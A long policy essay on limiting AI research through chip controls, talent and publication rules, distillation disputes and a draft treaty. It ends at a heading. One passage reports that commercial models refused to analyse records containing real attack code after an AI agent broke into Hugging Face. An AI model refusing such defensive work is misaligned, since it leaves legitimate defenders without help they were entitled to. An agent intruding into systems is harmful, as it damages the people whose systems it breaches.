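Export law can restrict AI chips because they are goods, but it does little to restrict scientific papers or the answers that a model sends abroad. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. According to Scher, chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. American licensing rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can restrict sales between two other countries.

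Chips are therefore the easiest input to control. But controlling them would stop research only if the controls stayed effective and research needed many chips, and both conditions are in serious doubt.

### From tiers to case-by-case sales

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and companies soon found ways round the rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think tank's history of the controls, explains that officials had relied too heavily on one measurement, the speed at which chips exchange data with one another. Manufacturers could understate that speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In September 2023 Huawei brought out a phone whose processor SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, although American officials had tried to stop Chinese factories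 at 14 nanometres. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 18 allies and partners could keep buying chips with few restrictions, most other countries could import a limited amount of compute, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could import none. Buyers that accepted security conditions could get access to large clusters of chips. The rule came close to deciding which states could develop frontier AI rather than only use it.

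Chip companies and several partner governments protested. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the 18 months between, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that, under one part still in force, they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company will use them elsewhere.

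The Trump administration loosened the controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which is essentially an H100 with more memory. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of a product to China at half of its American sales and required buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The government also collected a 25% tariff.

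In July a US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent got their first deliveries in August. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the third quarter. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

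By then the Chinese government had been turning away most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Chinese-made chips already lead the Chinese market, according to James. Chinese chipmakers had gained customers because the American controls barred those customers from buying Nvidia's better products. When Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing had a reason to keep them buying Chinese chips.

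### Smuggled and rented chips

Licensed sales are only part of China's supply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. If the estimate is roughly right, far more chips have entered China despite the controls than the two H200 allowances would have let in.

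The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the treasury secretary said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Although chips are easier to trace than ideas, a government may choose not to trace them if it has other aims.

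Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The controls applied to shipments but did not clearly cover rented computing power, a gap the Remote Access Security Act was meant to close.

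On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap without waiting for Congress. It avoided the question of whether renting out chips is an export by regulating the chips that data centres buy. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

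The rule is expensive. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The investment bank Jefferies expects Nvidia to lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

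Compute counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s in one data centre or several linked ones. At peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Sanders bill would pause development. The rule is therefore a real obstacle to a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model on rented chips, but it hardly hinders algorithm research, much of which needs only eight chips.

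The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) takes this as evidence that technological leads don't last. But a gap in test scores can't be converted into a lead measured in months or chips. And if Chinese companies trained their models on banned hardware, then the controls leaked, and the models are little evidence of what those companies could have done without it.

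### Eight chips

The final training run for a model needs a great many chips at once, but researchers can often test a new training method on a much smaller model. The figure of eight H100s comes from a study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, who examined the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these two because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described their training in detail.

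*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in frontier models and the earlier versions they built on. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave it.

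Many of the totals are tiny by current standards. The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, including experiments that left out one part at a time, and ran each model on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 is more than ten times as fast as that machine and, at peak speed, could repeat all the work in about eleven hours. At the other extreme, a method that trains models to predict several words at once took almost 4 × 10²³ operations, about 10,000 times as many as the transformer. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. One divides work among thousands of chips, so researchers need thousands of chips to test it.

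Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on either the number of operations they may use in a given period or the hardware they may own. Even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware. ByteDance's H200 allowance alone would have supplied more than 12,000 clusters of eight chips.

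Some of the study's limits suggest that research needs more computing power than it measured. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. Thirteen of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure, including six of the seven that took more than 10²³ operations, so the hardware results probably make a cap of eight chips look weaker than it would be. Eight H100s would need about five months at peak speed to repeat even the smallest of those six.

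But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner, let their machines run for longer, and look for methods that suit small systems. Barnett's totals are lower bounds on what the researchers used, and the researchers may have needed less. The study also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Including these could change the result in either direction.

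The computing used to develop innovations is rising quickly. Excluding innovations that took almost no operations, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that need a significant number of operations will use about 10²⁴. Caps at those levels might then slow research, but they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

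How much a cap would slow research in 2028 depends on why researchers are using more chips. If they have found most of the improvements that take little compute and the remaining ones need large experiments, a cap of eight chips will rule out more of them every year. If they use more chips simply because they have more, the cap will mostly make them use chips more carefully. Barnett's data can't separate these explanations, because nobody in the sample was working under a cap.

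### Methods that pay off only at scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, although some are worth far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at MIT measured what individual methods contribute by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones and seeing how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the compute. All of them together improved efficiency less than tenfold, whereas an earlier estimate had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

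The team then trained transformers at a range of sizes, along with LSTMs, which most language models used before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. At 2023 budgets, the advantage would be 352 times even for an early version of the transformer.

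A second change, Chinchilla scaling, also mattered more in larger models. It is a rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. The two changes together account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct, on a scale where every doubling counts the same. In total, the methods the team studied improved efficiency about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year.

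Gundlach and colleagues infer that limiting compute would make improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use. A method that looks mediocre in a small test may be the most important one in a large model, and a researcher with eight chips would have no way to find that out.

Barnett's catalogue includes both major changes, Chinchilla scaling and the transformer, but his caps would have blocked only the first. Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ operations to work out, around a hundred times as many as a cap at GPT-2's level would allow. The transformer was much more valuable and took far fewer operations than the cap allows, and its advantage was already noticeable at the scale of 2017. So a strict cap on research would not have prevented the discovery of the transformer, but a cap on training would have kept anyone from getting most of its benefit.

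The study's "small scale" is also very small. Its estimate that progress could have been only about 20-fold over the period applies to training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which an H100 can perform in ten seconds. Eight H100s running at peak speed for a year could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times the 2023 budget used as the study's large scale. The largest transformers trained for the study had only 29 million parameters, so its figures for large models are extrapolations, and it covers nothing after 2023. The study gives good reason to expect that a cap would keep researchers from finding some valuable methods, but it can't be used to estimate how many they would miss with eight chips.

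### How long a fixed limit lasts

Better algorithms also weaken a limit on training itself. Suppose a government wants to prevent anyone from building a certain dangerous system, which today would take 100 times as much compute as the legal maximum. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, a system that needs *K* times the cap comes under it after *t* years, where

*t* = ln *K* / ln *r*

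Barnett puts *r* at about 3. The system then becomes possible under the cap after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If *r* is only 1.3, it takes about 17.5 years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | System needs 10 times the cap | 100 times the cap | 1,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 17.6 years | 26.3 years |

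The middle row uses the rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The rate in the last row is close to their estimate for very small training runs, which is 20-fold progress over eleven years, or about 1.3-fold a year.

How fast the compute needed would fall under a cap is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from years when developers had more compute every year, and part of the gain came from using methods at ever larger scales. A global cap would remove that part, so the compute needed would probably fall more slowly. Capping only one country would slow the fall much less, because researchers elsewhere would keep testing methods at scale and publishing some of them.

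For a state that wants a permanent ban, any fixed limit on compute is only a delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, making the limit ten times stricter adds only about two years. Slowing that improvement to 1.3-fold a year would make any limit last more than four times as long. This is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

More efficient methods are less of a worry for a state that only wants to stay ahead of a rival, because they help both sides. A country with ten times as much compute keeps its advantage as long as the ratio holds. By the same arithmetic, a rival with a tenth of the compute but equally good methods would match a given American system about two years later. That delay could be very valuable to Washington, even though the rival would eventually build everything the United States had built.

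A government could also lower the limit every year to keep up with better algorithms, but this would work for only a few years. The November rule counts processing power instead of chips, so faster chips do not weaken it, but better algorithms do. If BIS cut its threshold to a third each year, the threshold would fall from about 750 H100s to about eight in just over four years. Schools, hospitals and small companies would then need permission for ordinary computing, and a researcher who ignored the limit would probably go unnoticed.

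## Can researchers and ideas be kept inside a country?

Limiting chips doesn't prevent most small experiments, so a government that wants to restrict algorithm research also has to deal with researchers and what they know. It can stop researchers at the border, but stopping their ideas is harder because researchers can share them abroad without leaving the country.

### Where the researchers are

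Far more leading AI researchers work in the United States than took their first degree there. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and counted them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China, so if that trend continued, China has since caught up.

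Pay is one reason to work in America. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But Chinese companies no longer depend on people who trained abroad. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

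The United States screens researchers mainly by their connections. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, whatever their connections. A 2021 memorandum, NSPM-33, requires applicants for federal research grants to disclose their foreign ties, and agencies can refuse to fund anyone tied to a hostile government. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, objects that refusing funding protects the government's money but not the research, because the rejected applicant still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money abroad.

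Donovan, who used to handle research security in the White House science office, wants the government to classify the few findings that need protection and leave the rest open. Reagan's 1985 directive already calls for this. But the National Science Foundation has no official who can classify anything as secret, and Donovan has heard that reviews of its new findings almost never happen.

China tries to stop some of its AI researchers from leaving. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms, which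 gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue covers know-how as well as goods, but Beijing has not used it to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of some of their best models.

Britain requires most postgraduates and researchers from outside Europe and a few allied countries to get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can work on sensitive technologies. The Guardian found that the Foreign Office refused 1,104 applicants in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. A refusal does not stop an applicant from joining a Chinese laboratory instead.

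### Qian Xuesen

In the 1950s the United States drove out a scientist who went on to lead China's missile and space programmes. Qian Xuesen had come from China in the 1930s and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which did much of America's early work on rockets. In 1950 officials accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. When he tried to go home they stopped him, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and they did not deport him until 1955. According to Donovan, Qian was so angry that he later refused to take part in events celebrating the return of normal relations between the two countries.

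Qian's knowledge was still valuable to China after the five-year wait. China needed someone who could plan a missile programme and train engineers more than it needed the latest American designs, and those skills do not go out of date quickly.

China would very likely have built missiles without Qian, though perhaps some years later. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers in the late 1950s, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Donovan therefore goes too far in blaming Qian's deportation for the strategic situation the United States faces today.

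Qian's case is also a poor guide to AI because China had hardly anyone else with his experience. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for Beijing today joins a large profession that already builds models close to the best. That researcher would mainly add knowledge known only inside the leading laboratories, such as an unpublished method or which expensive experiments failed. A few hundred people may have such knowledge, but visa rules affect many thousands who don't.

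Donovan's other example is Erdal Arıkan, who left the United States for Turkey because the US government would not support long-term work in theoretical mathematics. Arıkan later invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in radio signals, and published them in 2009. Huawei then used them in 5G networks. Keeping him in America might have helped an American company develop the codes first, but Huawei's engineers could still have read his paper.

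### How ideas cross a border

Publication is the easiest way for an idea to spread. A year after Google's researchers published the transformer, OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used it. After reading a paper, a competent team needs only the time to test the method and train a model with it.

AI companies restrict publication even when no law requires it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, data and training method secret, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic.

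But selling a product reveals that the method behind it works, which encourages rivals to look for the method themselves. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of Epoch AI's guess for o1.

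People in other countries can download open weights as soon as a company posts them. On Epoch AI's index of overall ability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten in 2025. These figures measure how soon someone releases the weights of an equally capable model, however they built it. Using that model can take longer because it may need a lot of hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it.

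Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Trade secret law forbids them to pass on specific secrets, but courts have trouble separating these from ordinary skill. California, which has many of the leading American laboratories, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. There seem to be no good measurements of how fast methods spread this way. A new employee can explain a method on the first day, but the employer might then need three months for a training run. Researchers move both to and from the companies with the most compute. Epoch AI mentions some who left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with much less compute, but notes that others leave universities for the richest companies.

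Theft can be faster still, because stolen weights can be used immediately. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download them from file-sharing sites. Stolen documents take longer to use. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had started copying files about Google's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. The case does not show how much time such a theft saves a rival.

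China's best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The gap reflects the combined effect of all these routes, China's own research, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An earlier Reuters review of military research found researchers using American models'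 answers to train systems for China's armed forces (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

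China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation was groundless. It argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found prominent American companies building products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those models had given the weights away. The American complaint is about developers who disguise their identity to get answers that the seller's terms bar them from using to train a competitor.

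The agencies published little evidence, and some of it is careless. They listed twelve models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but three of them, including GPT-5, did not come out until August or September 2025. They also said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But the export order took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks soon after its release on 9 June, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to use it before announcing Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but much too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. In July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already complained that there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical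 innovations.

Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP. These included 28.8 million from Alibaba, 13 million from MiniMax and only 150,000 from DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained about one billion, whereas distilling its R1 model into another model takes about four billion. Anthropic's figures therefore hardly suggest that DeepSeek depended on Claude, though it may have taken much more from other American models.

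An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Epoch AI independently estimates that distillation lets a company match broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, but it calls this estimate weak. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, so distillation could explain only part of how such companies keep up. A developer also usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

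Whether ideas can be kept inside a country affects what a restriction could achieve. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that Americans should ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed down. China's progress would slow too, but only the part that comes from American models. If distilling American models saves a Chinese company two thirds of its compute, and algorithms improve threefold a year, losing access to distillation would set the company back about a year, or less if it could get more chips. That would be a large gain for Washington, since the gap has averaged only seven months since 2023. American companies could achieve much of this gain by keeping their best models from the public, but their ordinary customers would lose the models too.

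### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper is a mathematical model of that trade-off. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide whether to release the weights. If it withholds them, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, by stealing one, distilling one, building one or waiting for a foreign release. Each group *i* has a constant chance per year, *λᵢ*, of finding one, so the probability that it has succeeded by time *t* is

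*P*(*Tᵢ* ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*λᵢt*)

In the paper's main example, attackers get a substitute for the withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year, which takes them about 13 months on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and need about 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Whenever attackers are faster, withholding gives them an advantage over defenders that they would not have had if everyone had received the model at once. But attackers are not always faster, and withholding may delay unskilled attackers the most because they have few other ways to get such a model.

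A laboratory can also give selected defenders the model before releasing it to everyone. This helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. In the main example, where defenders take about five months on average, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders take an average of two years and attackers three months, it works only 11% of the time.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model under the company's control in 18.3%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The paper's inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured the real rates, so these percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Changing the range of assumptions alone moved the share for company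 control from 7.7% to 32.3%. Commey's analysis also counts an irreversible disaster as a fixed loss, so anyone who thinks a release could lead to a catastrophe can set that loss high enough to rule out release.

The delay that a restriction causes has to be measured separately for each group it affects. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Safeguards on commercial models delayed the company's engineers when they tried to analyse the attack, because the models refused to process records containing real attack code. The engineers finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download. It was made by the Chinese company Z.AI, one of the six companies that Washington accused two months later.

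Companies don't have to weigh such effects when they decide what to withhold. Controlling access protects a company's subscription income and lets it learn how customers use the model, whether or not anybody is safer. Commey infers that a company may withhold more than the public interest requires, or less if openness helps it against a competitor and the harm falls on others. What companies already keep secret is therefore not a reliable sign of which ideas are dangerous.

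### What the delay costs

A country that keeps foreign researchers out loses the work they would have done there. The American bomb project relied heavily on refugees such as Fermi and Szilard, and American AI companies rely on people who took their first degree in China. Those who come tend to stay, so by refusing a visa, the United States can lose a researcher's whole career to a competitor. Donovan names several scientists who have left the United States because of refused green cards, funding cuts or layoffs, including Kai Chen, who worked on ChatGPT and moved to Canada.

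Treating foreign ties with suspicion also has drawbacks. The National Institutes of Health investigated scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, and 119 of them, almost half, lost their jobs. In 2022 the Justice Department closed its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, after conceding that it had made people think the department treated those with Chinese ties differently. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, estimated that security could double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year. Universities that cut ties with China also learn less about what Chinese laboratories are doing, which matters more as those laboratories improve.

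Donovan relies mostly on individual cases, and nobody has a good figure for how much AI progress the United States has lost this way. The benefits of restrictions are measured no better, since Donovan knows of few public examples in which sharing basic research harmed national security. But most ideas can leave a country even if no one carries them out, so a broad limit on movement would probably delay rivals only a little and do a lot of harm. Vetting only the people who can copy a frontier model's weights is easier to justify, because it affects relatively few staff and could prevent a theft that would save a rival an entire training run.

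Withholding a particular result can also be worthwhile, as with the attacks on encryption in 2026, if defenders know how to use the extra months. There is no such obvious use for the time gained by withholding a general advance in training. Rivals are likely to find the advance within months, and researchers who cannot work on it in one country can move to another. They would have far fewer places to go if other countries restricted the same research.

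## What would a treaty limiting AI research forbid?

The fullest draft of such a treaty is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It has fifteen articles, written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

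The November 2025 text revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier version would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 countries, which would decide most matters by majority. In the November text, a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and its council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The two versions also define restricted research differently.

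### Superintelligence, training and chips

Article I bans ASI. Each member would promise not to develop it, not to let anyone in its territory do so, and not to permit work that would "materially advance" towards it. Scher and colleagues define ASI as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which is close to a test in the Sanders bill. Nobody could safely try that test on a finished system or reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the agreement relies on limits that inspectors can measure. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

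| Activity | Level | Rule in the November text |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval on site, approved techniques only |
| Training run | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Linked or neighbouring AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

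The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders bill would pause development, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current methods, and to leave some room for methods to improve. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. People could keep and use these models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

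The rules for medium-sized runs would be the most intrusive. A company or university would have to give officials supervised access to its code and data, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either country's inspectors could refuse. (In the web version, a run was normally approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.) These rules would also apply to fairly small projects. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, could reach 10²² operations in about a week. The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

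Members would have 120 days to move any group of chips larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no member could stockpile enough hardware to leave the agreement and quickly build ASI. Owners could run existing models on their chips, but would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not rule out banned training.

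These limits would stop large training runs but allow many of the experiments that lead to better methods. Eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study. Anyone could own 16 H100s without declaring them and use about 10²² operations without reporting it. The list of approved techniques would keep people from openly using a new method in a medium-sized run, but not from discovering it. The agreement therefore also restricts the research itself.

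### Article VIII

Under Article VIII of the November text, members would restrict only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". The article lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered computers, if they would allow someone to build ASI outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the training limits
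- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

The web version's *Article VIII* is much broader. Its first category covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their capabilities or efficiency even slightly. It also covers training methods suited to consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it has no exemption for applications.

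Both versions divide restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the Research Controls division, a unit of the technical body, review it. Prohibited research ("banned" in the web version) must stop. Neither version assigns any of the listed kinds of research to a class. The division would do that later, so a government signing the treaty could not know whether its chip designers' research would be monitored or have to stop.

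The division would also rule on unclear cases and revise the categories. Every member would have a representative on it, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. If a sudden discovery looked dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately extend the restrictions to cover it for 30 days. After that the extension would lapse unless both countries approved it, so a country whose laboratories had made the discovery could keep the work legal by refusing. In the web version, a majority of the council could keep the extension in force.

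Members must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, and the article's examples include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues explain the long list by giving the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part within its own jurisdiction.

The words "teaching" and "publishing" cover much more than that example. They would require the American government to suppress scientific papers. American courts put the Constitution above any treaty, and this is the kind of restriction they are least likely to allow. American export law exempts material that is already public, but Article VIII does not. The list of approved techniques implies that people could keep using older methods, though a cautious professor might still ask the division before lecturing on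 them.

### Four test cases

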